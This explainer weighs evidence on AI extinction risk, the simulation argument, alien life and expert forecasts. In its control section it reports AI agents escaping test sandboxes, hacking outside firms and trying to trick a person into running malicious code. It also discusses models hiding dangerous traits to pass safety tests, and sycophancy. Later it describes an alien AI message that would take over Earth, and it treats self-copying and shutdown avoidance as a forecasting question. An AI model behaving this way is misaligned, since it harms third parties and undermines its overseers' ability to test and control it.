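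AI has also improved quickly at writing mathematical proofs. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, but people had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them. A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard, solving five of the six problems with proofs written in ordinary language within the contest's time limit.

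The METR trend has had some independent scrutiny. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so this finding casts more doubt on the early part of the trend than on the recent part.

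A more serious objection is that AI may be improving mainly at work that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can automatically reward correct answers during training. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Even there, the newest model was "borderline above the bar" on a task where models had been clearly below it a year earlier.

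*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons for real work also doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would amount to a delay of about a year and a half. Naam finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one between June and October, so the delay could be considerably longer. The delay matters for forecasts about 2028, but much less for a premise with a deadline of 2070 or 2100.

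The evidence that AI is speeding up its own development is harder for outsiders to judge. METR examined this at Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to update on the fact that METR reached this conclusion, which is weaker evidence than the data would be because METR might have misread the data.

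In response to METR's findings, Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*) updated strongly towards AI soon automating AI research, but only moderately towards a runaway acceleration afterwards. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress once AI does all the research labour. A person can be nearly sure that very capable AI will arrive this century and still be quite unsure how abruptly.

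### Whether people could control it

OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agents hacked four firms, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute had already seen agents from both companies take unauthorised actions in its tests. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one of these agents tried to trick a person into running malicious code.

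These incidents leave little doubt that AI agents sometimes do harmful things nobody asked for. They are much weaker evidence that people would be unable to stop a more capable system. We should expect early incidents like these if control is very hard, but also if control is feasible and the safeguards are still immature. Boilers exploded regularly in the early decades of steam power, and engineers eventually made them fairly safe. The incidents should matter more to anyone who was optimistic because they believed test environments were secure.

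Some evidence points the other way. Developers have made models much better at doing what users ask by training them on people's ratings of their replies. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) found that people preferred the replies of a model trained this way to those of a standard model more than a hundred times its size. We would hope to see this if alignment is a tractable engineering problem, but we might see it even if alignment is very hard, because people can reward only what they can judge. The same training also encourages sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear.

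Good behaviour from a model too weak to take control should count as evidence about a stronger one, but only weak evidence. Suppose you have a 10% credence that a model is dangerous. You think a dangerous model would pass a certain safety test 60% of the time, by hiding what it is, and a safe one 90% of the time. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises your credence to 31%, while a pass has a likelihood ratio of two-thirds and lowers it to 7%. Weighted by the probability of each result, the two posteriors average 10%, because the average must always equal the prior. So if a failure would raise your credence, a pass has to lower it at least slightly, and it is a mistake to treat failures as proof of danger and passes as proof of cunning. But if models learn to recognise tests, a dangerous one may pass as often as a safe one, in which case a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 and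 the test provides no evidence.

The probability of the first premise has therefore changed much more than that of the second. Ord's estimate of one in ten is the product of a 50% chance of building something more intelligent than humanity and a 20% chance of then losing control. As an illustration, if recent progress is four times as probable when such AI is coming as when it isn't, the 50% rises to 80%. If the incidents and the safety research together have a likelihood ratio of 1.4 in favour of losing control, the 20% rises to 26%. Together, these changes would raise Ord's 10% to 21%. The first alone would raise it to 16%, and the second alone to 13%.

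Those likelihood ratios are only illustrative, but whatever their values, even certainty that such AI is coming could only double Ord's figure, to 20%. Anyone who has gone from 10% to 50% by this route must also have changed their mind a great deal about control. One legitimate reason for that change is that fast progress is also some evidence for the second premise, since researchers have less time to learn how to control very capable AI if it arrives sooner.

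### Silent stars and a disputed gas

No search for alien signals has produced a confirmed detection. If a search had probability d of detecting the signals if they existed, its failure multiplies the odds that they exist by a likelihood ratio of 1 − d. *How Much SETI Has Been Done?* (Wright, Kanodia and Lubar, 2018) likens the share of possible signals that astronomers have examined to a hot tub's share of the water in the Earth's oceans. So d is tiny for most kinds of signal, and the lack of detections should hardly change anyone's credence that they exist. But d is much larger for civilisations that rebuild whole galaxies, which is why their absence counted for more in the estimates by Sandberg and colleagues.

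Some astronomers search for life by looking for gases it might produce. In *New Constraints on DMS and DMDS in the Atmosphere of K2-18 b* (2025), Madhusudhan and colleagues reported signs of dimethyl sulfide, or a closely related gas, on a planet 124 light years away. Marine microbes make most of the dimethyl sulfide in Earth's air. The result had a significance of three sigma, meaning random noise would produce a signal this strong about 0.3% of the time.

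The 0.3% is the probability of the signal if there is only noise, so it does not imply a 99.7% chance of life on K2-18b. A lifeless planet could also appear to show the signal because of a poor choice of which gases to include in the model. *Insufficient evidence for DMS and DMDS in the atmosphere of K2-18 b* (Luque et al., 2025) analysed observations from several instruments together and found no statistically significant sign of either gas. Chemistry without life is another possible explanation, since astronomers have found dimethyl sulfide in a comet. If one lifeless planet in ten would yield data like these for any of these reasons, the likelihood ratio is at most 10, and a 1% credence in life there rises to no more than about 9%.

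Even a confirmed discovery of alien life would have a limited effect on the estimated risk of an invasion, because it would mainly be evidence about how easily life starts.

### 3I/ATLAS and the odds against a coincidence

In July 2025 a telescope in Chile spotted 3I/ATLAS, the third interstellar object ever seen in the solar system (Space Daily, 2026, *3I/ATLAS is only the third confirmed interstellar object ever detected*). The Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb soon suggested that it might be an alien probe. In *Is the Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS Alien Technology?* (2025), Hibberd, Crowl and Loeb put the chance of its passing so close to Venus, Mars and Jupiter at 0.005% or less. Loeb also put the chance of its path lying within five degrees of the plane of the planets' orbits at 0.2%.

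Like the 0.3% for K2-18b, these are probabilities of the observation if the object is natural, which is different from the probability that it is natural. The paper presents the idea largely as a teaching exercise. Loeb later ranked the object 4 on his own scale from 0 (natural) to 10, but that rank isn't a probability either.

The 0.2% is also too low, because it covers only paths on which the object travels in the opposite direction to the planets, as 3I/ATLAS does. An object going the same way as the planets would have seemed just as remarkable, and including those paths doubles the figure to 0.4%. The same problem applies to every feature that somebody picks out after seeing the data. If there are 500 independent features that astronomers could have found odd, and each has a 0.2% chance of occurring, an ordinary comet will have one of them on average.

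Suppose we accept the 0.2% anyway. If one interstellar object in a million is a probe, and a tenth of probes would arrive on a path like this, the likelihood ratio is 50 and the chance that 3I/ATLAS is a probe rises to one in 20,000. But 3I/ATLAS also has a coma, the cloud of gas that surrounds an active comet. Two of the three known interstellar objects have one, so we might expect about two-thirds of natural objects to have one. If one probe in a hundred would give off gas like a comet, the likelihood ratio for the coma is about 1/67. The chance of a probe then falls to about one in 1.3 million, slightly lower than the original one in a million.

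The coma's unusually high carbon dioxide content would support Loeb's case only if probes were more likely than comets to release carbon dioxide, and there is no obvious reason to expect that. Astronomers also have a natural explanation for the object. IBTimes UK's *Where is the 3I/ATLAS Now?* (2026) reports that it could be a 12-billion-year-old relic that formed in extreme cold, and that NASA dismisses the claim that it is a probe. With only three interstellar objects on record, nobody knows what a typical one looks like. In an interview with Todd (2026), *We had a visitor from a distant corner of our Galaxy*, the astronomer Cyrielle Opitom, who co-led a study of the comet, explains why we will find many more very soon. Those discoveries should help to show whether 3I/ATLAS was unusual.

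### UFO reports

In 2026 the White House chose Loeb to lead a council of outside scientists studying UFOs. The Associated Press' *Harvard professor with polarizing alien theories* (2026) reports that by the end of June the Pentagon had released three batches of files, from decades-old FBI reports to recent military videos, and that its investigating office said it had seen no evidence of alien life. Loeb's working assumption is that people made the objects. Steve Desch, an astrophysicist who has challenged some of his theories, thinks his appointment casts doubt on the whole project.

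The released files are a modest piece of evidence. Suppose you had a 1% credence that visitors are here, and thought that if they were, there was a 30% chance the files would show it clearly. Since they don't, your credence should fall to 0.7%. Someone who thinks the government would hide the proof should lower it by less, but can't treat the lack of proof as a sign of visitors, for the same reason that a passed safety test can't be a sign of danger. (Loeb himself rejects the cover-up theories. His impression is that some of the objects baffle the government.)

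In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on Why UFOs are not Aliens* (2023), Yudkowsky, who has bet heavily against an alien explanation, argues that real visitors wouldn't match UFO reports. Anything able to cross interstellar space would probably be far more intelligent than we are, and known physics would let it watch us with robots the size of bacteria. If the visitors wanted to hide, we would see nothing. If they wanted to help us openly, people would not be dying of cancer, and if they wanted neither, they would have taken the solar system apart for matter and energy. Very few goals would lead them to hide but occasionally fly around in large, visible vehicles. In terms of likelihood ratios, he thinks the reports would be improbable even if visitors were here.

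The philosopher Magnus Vinding replies that the three options leave out plausible alternatives. Visitors might prefer to stay hidden but show themselves now and then to test our reactions, to interfere with nuclear weapons, or to get us used to them slowly, as primatologists do with wild apes. Larger craft might have more computing power or be easier to manoeuvre. Vinding argues that Yudkowsky's reasons don't justify ignoring the possibility that aliens explain UFOs, though he doesn't claim that they are the most likely explanation.

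Vinding also argues that we should take our own existence into account. Most aliens that reached the solar system might well strip it bare, but then we wouldn't exist. For example, if there were 1,000 equally likely scenarios with aliens nearby, they might consume the solar system in 990, hide perfectly in nine, and hide but sometimes be visible in one. Our existence rules out the first 990, so the share of scenarios in which we sometimes see them rises from 0.1% to 10%.

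This is correct, and it weakens Yudkowsky's appeal to what the vast majority of alien minds would do. But our existence is just as compatible with there being no aliens nearby. Taking our existence into account removes the 990 scenarios without changing the odds between sometimes-visible visitors and no visitors at all. Those odds still depend on the prior, and Vinding's is high. He suggests successfully hidden aliens near Earth may deserve a prior of 1% to 10%, or even more.

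The two also disagree about how much the reports themselves should count. Even if Vinding is right about motives, there would be plenty of UFO reports without any aliens, because people see planets, balloons and drones, and sensors malfunction. The mere existence of unexplained reports therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Vinding points to particular cases, such as the 2004 encounter reported by crew from the aircraft carrier *Nimitz* and the 2019 USS *Omaha* incident, in which two radar systems and an infrared camera tracked objects. These are better evidence, but military crews watch so much sky with so many instruments that a few cases will remain puzzling after investigation, with or without aliens.

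Suppose Vinding is right enough that there is a 5% chance of aliens near Earth, and one in a hundred such groups would sometimes let us see them. The prior for sometimes-visible visitors is then 0.05%, and if the best cases have a combined likelihood ratio of 2, the posterior is about 0.1%. That is too high to ignore completely, as Vinding says, though it depends almost entirely on the assumed 5%. We would also have little reason to fear an attack, since these visitors would have had decades to carry one out.

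### Why almost nothing bears on the simulation hypothesis

Because a good simulation would look ordinary from the inside, nearly every observation has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Even a report of a glitch is weak evidence for a simulation, because people misremember and hallucinate in unsimulated worlds too. A lack of glitches is also only weak evidence against one, since, as Bostrom points out, simulators could edit the memory of anyone who noticed a fault.

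Physicists have proposed at least one test of the simulation hypothesis. Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012), in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, considered a universe computed on a cubic grid, the way physicists now simulate small volumes of space. The grid could make the highest-energy cosmic rays favour certain directions. Finding that pattern would be striking, although an unsimulated universe might also have a grid-like structure. We would learn very little from not finding it. If one simulation in a hundred would show the pattern, its absence lowers a 20% credence in the hypothesis to 19.8%.

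Progress in AI is perhaps the most relevant recent evidence on the simulation hypothesis, because it makes it more plausible that somebody could one day fill a simulated world with humanlike characters. It doesn't show that the characters would be conscious, or that anyone would want to make billions of them. If the progress of the past two years is 1.2 times as probable in a simulation as outside one, it raises a 20% credence that we are simulated to 23%.

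## Checking that the three numbers fit together

A person can give each of the three claims a defensible probability and still be inconsistent, because the claims share premises. For example, very capable AI would make simulations easier to run, and the chance that civilisations destroy themselves affects how likely each claim is.

Two rules from earlier sections reveal most inconsistencies. A claim can't be more probable than something it implies, so nobody should give a higher probability to our simulators switching us off than to our having simulators. And, as in the calculation of model error, your credence in a claim must equal the average of the credences you would have in it if some other claim were true and if that other claim were false, weighted by the probability of each case.

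Suppose you think there is a 40% chance that every civilisation dies out before it can run simulations, and a 50% chance that we are simulated if that is false. We can't be simulated if every civilisation dies out first, so your overall credence in the simulation hypothesis should be half of the remaining 60%, or 30%. If your overall credence is 50%, at least one of the three numbers has to change.

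### How much AI risk matters to the simulation argument

The first of Bostrom's three claims is that almost no civilisations last long enough to run simulations of their past. AI extinction is one way to fail, so it might seem that anyone worried about AI should doubt that we are simulated. Bostrom's formula shows that the effect is usually small. Suppose each civilisation that gets far enough runs an average of 1,000 simulated histories:

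| Share of civilisations that survive | Simulated histories per original | Share of histories like ours that are simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 500 | 99.8% |
| 1% | 10 | 91% |
| One in 10,000 | 0.1 | 9% |

If AI destroys 90% of civilisations instead of 10%, the simulated share falls only from 99.9% to 99.0%.

The table treats the survival rate as known. This matters a great deal for a pessimist, because two people who both put our chance of destruction at 99% can need very different credences that we are simulated. If one thinks each civilisation independently has a 1% chance of surviving, her credence should be 91%. If the other is 99% sure that no civilisation can control AI, and thinks that otherwise they all survive, his credence should be about 1%.

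With more ordinary figures, neither reading makes much difference. If you put the risk from AI at 10%, and all of it comes from the possibility that AI destroys every civilisation, your credence in the simulation hypothesis falls from 20% to 18%.

The constraint is tighter in the other direction. Bostrom points out that if almost no civilisations reach the advanced stage, we almost certainly won't either. Someone who gives humanity only a 5% chance of never reaching that stage therefore can't give much more than 5% to the claim that almost no civilisations reach it. If she also gives the simulation hypothesis 1%, she must either be about 94% sure that almost no advanced civilisation runs such simulations or reject an assumption of the argument, such as that simulated people could be conscious.

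We can't infer the first claim from our own bad prospects, though. In Bostrom's example, an approaching meteor would be terrible news for us but not for civilisations in general. A reckless race between particular AI companies might be similar. His first claim also has no deadline, since humanity could stay near its present level for a very long time before dying out. Someone can therefore accept it and still think AI extinction by 2100 is unlikely.

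### An AI that outlives its makers

All this assumes that when AI destroys a civilisation, nothing is left that could run a simulation. Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, argue that aliens or AIs, and not only our descendants, could simulate us. An AI might simulate many civilisations around the time they build an AI, to estimate what other AIs exist in the universe. Human extinction would then do little to block the simulation argument.

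Cirkovic (2015), in *Linking simulation argument to the AI risk*, concludes the opposite, that under a range of plausible scenarios the link with AI makes it less likely that we are simulated. He infers that we should give more priority to older dangers such as nuclear winter and supervolcanoes. Under Bostrom's formula, the simulated share depends on what hostile AIs do after destroying their civilisations. Even if AI destroys every civilisation, the share would still be 91% if one AI in a hundred each ran 1,000 simulated histories. But it is only a guess that any would do this, and an AI that understood its rivals well enough might have no use for simulated people.

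Believing that AI could be *powerful* is a better reason to raise your credence in the simulation hypothesis than believing that it could be *dangerous*. Suppose you think that only a superintelligent AI could run these simulations, and you would put the simulation hypothesis at 40% if such an AI were possible. If you are 50% sure that it is possible, your credence in the hypothesis should be 20%. If recent progress makes you 90% sure, your credence should rise to 36%, unless you have also changed your mind about something else.

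The forum post *Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI* makes a more personal argument. About 100 billion people have lived, and perhaps 1,000 were among the first to try to influence the creation of superintelligence. Your chance of being one of them would be one in 100 million outside a simulation, but might be quite high in a simulation built to study that event.

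But almost everyone is exceptional in some way they notice only afterwards, as with the odd features of 3I/ATLAS. Turchin and colleagues add that we should compare such a person only with people who know about the simulation argument, many of whom also work on these risks. If one in ten of them does, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 10. The argument has no force for everybody else, because somebody had to be among the first.

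### The Great Filter

The risk of AI catastrophe is linked to the chance of alien contact because the sky looks empty. The visible universe has about a billion trillion stars, and none seems to have produced a civilisation that spread out and rebuilt its surroundings. *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) lists nine steps from dead matter to such a civilisation, including the first reproducing molecules, complex cells, tool-using animals with big brains, our present stage and colonisation. At least one step must be much harder than it looks. If the steps behind us were easy, the hard one is more likely to be ahead of us, which makes our prospects worse.

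*Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé, 2023) describes a short version of the Drake equation that makes this precise. The expected number of spreading civilisations is N × p × q, where N is the number of planets on which life could start, p is the chance that any given one produces a civilisation like ours, and q is the chance that such a civilisation goes on to spread. If N is 10^20, p × q can't be much above 10^-20, or we should expect to see other civilisations. So q can be one half if p is about 10^-20, but if p is one in a billion, q can't be much more than one in 100 billion.

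We can't infer that p is high from the fact that life on Earth got through every step so far. Hanson compares life's history to picking five locks in an hour by trial and error, when they would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. You will almost always fail, but when you succeed, the three hardest locks take about the same time, between 0.20 and 0.24 hours each on average. So after a success, we can't tell from the timing how hard the hard steps were.

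*Could AI be the Great Filter?* (Bailey, 2023) and *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact* (The Conversation) suggest that AI may be the obstacle. Ordinary estimates of AI risk are far too low for AI to play that role. If AI destroyed 90% of civilisations, it would account for one of the twenty factors of ten that need explaining. If it destroyed 99%, it would account for two. Turchin finds it hard to imagine any catastrophe that would destroy every civilisation, because some would be lucky, united, or choose not to build the dangerous technology.

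### Whether a destructive AI would be visible

*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a 2012 forum essay on "unfriendly AI" (UFAI), raises a further objection. An AI that destroyed its makers in pursuit of some goal would probably go on to collect matter and energy from other stars, but we see no intelligence spreading in this way. The essay concludes that the more confident you are that the filter lies ahead of us, the less confident you should be that AI is the main danger, and vice versa.

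One reply is that the AI might spread too fast for anyone to see it coming. At 99.9% of the speed of light, it could cross our galaxy's 100,000 light years and arrive only about a century after the light from its departure. But if this were common, AIs would have taken most planets long ago, and most civilisations with an empty sky would have arisen much earlier than ours did.

Another reply is that the AI might stay at home, perhaps because its only goal is to stimulate its own reward signal, or might destroy itself, as Turchin suggests. Both are possible, but one or the other would have to happen almost every time to explain the silence.

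I think the objection succeeds against AI as the Great Filter, but it is not much of a reason to think AI is safe. From another galaxy, humans spreading across the stars would look much like an AI that had killed them and was spreading in their place, so the empty sky is almost no help in deciding which outcome is more likely. The essay grants that a planet might have one chance in a googol (10^100) of producing intelligent life, which might then have one chance in ten of surviving AI. In that case AI would be by far our biggest problem, even though it had nothing to do with why the sky is empty.

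Katja Grace argues in *SIA doomsday the filter is ahead* that we should expect the filter to be ahead of us, using the self-indication assumption (SIA), which gives extra weight to hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. In her example, the filter is equally likely to be in any of three places, one of them ahead of us. Three times as many civilisations reach our stage in that case as in either of the others, so its probability rises from a third to 60%. With realistic numbers of planets, a filter ahead of us would be close to certain.

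Thomas's argument about simulations gives the same kind of extra weight to worlds with more people like us, so anyone who accepts the weighting there has to accept it here. But applying it in both places undermines Grace's conclusion. The weighting would make us almost sure that we are simulated, and the empty sky could then be just part of the simulation and little evidence of what happens to civilisations outside it.

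### Grabby aliens

Hanson later developed a model in which some civilisations, which he calls "grabby", expand quickly and keep the planets they take. Naudé explains that the model starts from the puzzle that humanity seems to have appeared very early in the history of the universe. If grabby civilisations eventually fill the universe, a species like ours has to appear early or not at all. We don't see any grabby civilisations, which in the model implies that they expand at more than half the speed of light. Hanson expects us to meet one in about 500 million years.

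A grabby civilisation could easily be an AI that had killed its makers. Under the model, someone can therefore believe in both expanding, destructive AIs and an empty sky, provided such AIs are rare enough to be far away. The model does not estimate how often the makers survive. It also gives little reason to fear an invasion, because an arrival that is equally likely at any time in the next 500 million years has about a one in 7 million chance of happening by 2100.

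Discovering aliens could still be a bad sign. In *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news*, Hanson (2021) treats the size of the filter still ahead of us as the key question. Microbes on Mars that arose independently of life on Earth would suggest that the first steps are easy, which would leave more of the filter for later steps, though some of those, such as complex cells, are also behind us. Such a discovery should raise your credence in some kind of future catastrophe, but not specifically in an AI that spreads.

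A late filter also lowers the probability that we are simulated if it destroys civilisations before they can run simulations. If it only keeps them from travelling, they could still run as many simulations as they like.

### Being switched off

If we are simulated, the simulators could end our world. Turchin and colleagues rank ten reasons why they might. The top reason is that we start to use more computing power than they can spare. The next is that they built the simulation to study the arrival of AI and have no use for it afterwards. Turchin and colleagues conclude that our simulation would probably end within tens to hundreds of years, unless its purpose is to bring back the dead.

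They argue partly that you should expect to find yourself somewhere in the middle of a simulation's run, so a short past suggests a short future. The rest of their argument is guesses about the budgets and motives of beings we know nothing about, and they call their picture of the most likely simulation "very tentative".

If their conclusion holds, and simulations like ours end at a constant rate, after 200 years on average, a simulated world has about a 31% chance of ending by 2100. For someone with a 20% credence in the simulation hypothesis, the overall risk is about 6%, twice the XPT experts' median for AI extinction. Anyone who finds this absurd would need to lower the 20% credence or reject the 200-year average. With a credence of 0.1% to 1%, the range Schwitzgebel defends, the overall risk is 0.03% to 0.3%.

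*Why Running Simulations May Mean the End is Near*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, considers stacks of simulations like the one in Harris's argument, where every level adds to the risk. If each of ten levels below us had a 1% chance of shutting down in a given period, our risk would be 9.6%. Turchin and colleagues reply that simulated time usually runs faster than the simulators' time, so a century for them could be thousands of years for us.

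We might also cause the shutdown ourselves. Harris's case against running ancestor simulations builds on the work of Preston Greene, whose *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* also warns against experiments that test whether we are in a simulation. Most such experiments would find nothing, and a positive result might ruin the simulation for its owners. Our survival of the experiments so far is no more reassuring here than it was for particle colliders.

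### A message from an alien AI

Turchin worries much less about an alien invasion than about a radio message. *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI* describes how an attack through the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) might work. A bright beacon attracts astronomers to a weaker signal, which uses pictures to teach them the symbols for electronic parts. The signal then gives plans for a simple computer, a program to run on it, and bait such as cures for every disease. The program is an AI that takes over and turns the Earth into another transmitter. Messages that copy themselves this way would spread like spam, so they might outnumber honest ones.

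The attack requires aliens whose signals have reached us but whose ships have not. Ships have yet to reach about 27% of the volume the signals have reached if the aliens expand at 90% of the speed of light, and 3% if they expand at 99%.

One published estimate gives a 99% chance that this or some other objection makes the danger minimal, and a 10% to 20% chance of extinction within a thousand years otherwise. Multiplying the remaining 1% by that range gives an overall risk of 0.1% to 0.2%, which the author calls "highly non-robust". Turchin thinks we are most vulnerable between inventing computers and building our own advanced AI, so much of that risk could come in the next few decades.

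Naudé gives no probability, but argues that any advanced aliens we meet will probably be AIs and that they will be dangerous. One of his arguments is a simple game in which a civilisation that detects another does best to strike first. This result follows directly from the payoffs he chose, which give the attacker a benefit and no penalty for striking, and zero for any other choice. He mentions that an attack could reveal the attacker's position, but he leaves this risk out of the payoffs.

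He also suggests that we should develop AI faster, to protect ourselves. This would make sense only if the extra risk from hurrying were smaller than the alien risk it removed. If the alien risk is 0.2% and hurrying raises the risk of AI extinction from 3% to 3.3%, hurrying adds more risk than it could remove.

### Which combinations hold together

When two of these credences conflict, the one with less evidence behind it should usually change, and that is most often the credence in the simulation hypothesis. The verdicts below assume Bostrom's formula and his indifference principle.

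| Combination | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 10% risk of AI extinction, 20% that we are simulated | Coherent | The AI risk lowers the 20% by a tenth at most |
| AI is very likely to kill us, and the Great Filter is behind us | Coherent | Life can be extremely rare and AI deadly as well |
| 99% that AI destroys us, 90% that we are simulated | Coherent only if each civilisation has its own separate chance | If all survive or none do, the 90% should be about 1% |
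| 5% that humanity never reaches the advanced stage, 1% that we are simulated | Strained | It needs near-certainty that advanced civilisations don't run simulations |
| AI is the Great Filter, and hostile AIs spread between the stars | Strained | We should see them, unless they move at almost the speed of light |
| Superhuman AI is impossible, but an alien one threatens us | Contradictory | The alien threat requires superhuman AI |
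| 20% that we are simulated, 31% that a simulation would end by 2100, 1% total risk of extinction by then | Contradictory | The first two figures already imply about 6% |

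## Asking people for very small probabilities

Many of the best-known figures for AI extinction, including the 3% and the 0.38% used so far, are answers people gave when asked for a number. Hardly anyone has practice with tail probabilities, those below about 1%. A weather forecaster who often says 70% soon learns whether it rains on about 70% of those days. To get the same feedback on one-in-a-million forecasts, you would have to make millions of them. The answers therefore depend a good deal on whom you ask, and can depend even more on how you phrase the question.

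### The tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then compared reasons in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, moved into mixed teams, and updated their forecasts once more after reading another team's summary of its arguments.

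Nobody can pay a forecaster in 2022 for being right about 2100. The organisers therefore offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted what other participants would forecast. They could check those predictions straight away, but someone may be good at guessing other participants' forecasts without knowing much about the next eighty years.

These are the median forecasts for 2100, with the experts in each row being specialists in that risk where the row names one:

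| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI catastrophe | About 2% | 12% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

The superforecasters' median probability of extinction from non-human causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, was about 0.004%, or one in 25,000. Although they were the more sceptical group, they thought AI was roughly ninety times as likely as those causes to drive humanity extinct this century.

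The experts were not a random sample of their fields. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members work on extinction risks. The dropout rate was 51% among the experts and 19% among the superforecasters. One commenter suspects that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, which would raise their estimates.

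Participants who gave a higher risk for AI also tended to give higher risks for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Knowledge of AI alone wouldn't obviously produce that pattern, so part of the difference between two people's figures for AI may come from how fragile they think the world is in general, or from how comfortable they are writing down a very small number.

### Four months of argument

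The tournament was meant to test whether good arguments would bring the two groups together. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the organisers report that neither side materially changed the other's views. They suggest that people looked for evidence confirming what they already thought, and did so more freely on questions where they would never face the embarrassment of being proved wrong. As support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long term but not the short term, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

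The first of those observations doesn't necessarily reflect a mistake, since a person can consistently expect little danger by 2030 and a great deal by 2100. Overestimating how much other people worry is harder to justify.

Some participants blamed the format. One said they had never changed their mind much in a comment thread and wanted calls instead. Another recalled being on a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous users and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the question.

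The organisers tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people and more contact, including video calls. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were experts worried about AI, whom staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and other effective altruists had recommended. Over eight weeks the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, which here covers the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction:

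| Group | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Measured in odds, the gap between the groups shrank from about 330-fold to about 210-fold. But many participants said the project's arguments weren't the reason they changed their estimates.

The sceptics and the concerned group both thought powerful AI was likely, but they disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant work by 2100. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

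The participants also looked for "cruxes", short-term questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators such as METR would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Even learning the answer to that question would be expected to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. Most of the disagreement was about things nobody will observe this decade.

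One commenter on the study thinks the result counts heavily against the concerned group. The commenter argues that if a long argument fails to persuade clever people who have good forecasting records and little to lose by changing their minds, it probably isn't good enough. The concerned group has more at stake, since its members would be doing some of the most important work in history if they were right. This is a reasonable point, but superforecasters earned their records on questions that resolve within about two years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that only 38 of the XPT's 172 questions have known outcomes so far. The sceptics also failed to persuade the concerned group, though the median sceptic put in 80 hours of work.

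### Newer figures

All of those estimates date from 2022 and 2023, and most of them from before ChatGPT. The best newer source is a standing panel. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe how 339 experts from industry, academia and policy make forecasts every month. In May and June 2026 the panel (known as LEAP) considered AI catastrophe, using the same definition as the XPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios:

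| AI catastrophe by | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Someone who gave each scenario a 50% chance, and ignored everything in between, would put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 6%.

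Even the 10% figure for rapid progress is slightly below the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave in 2022. LEAP recruited a different and much larger group, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried. It would also be misleading to quote the 10% as the experts' forecast without saying that it assumes rapid progress.

The usual order of the groups reverses for a smaller disaster. For an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median superforecaster gave 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters evidently don't give low probabilities to everything involving AI, but they disagree with the experts about whether a disaster would go on to kill hundreds of millions of people.

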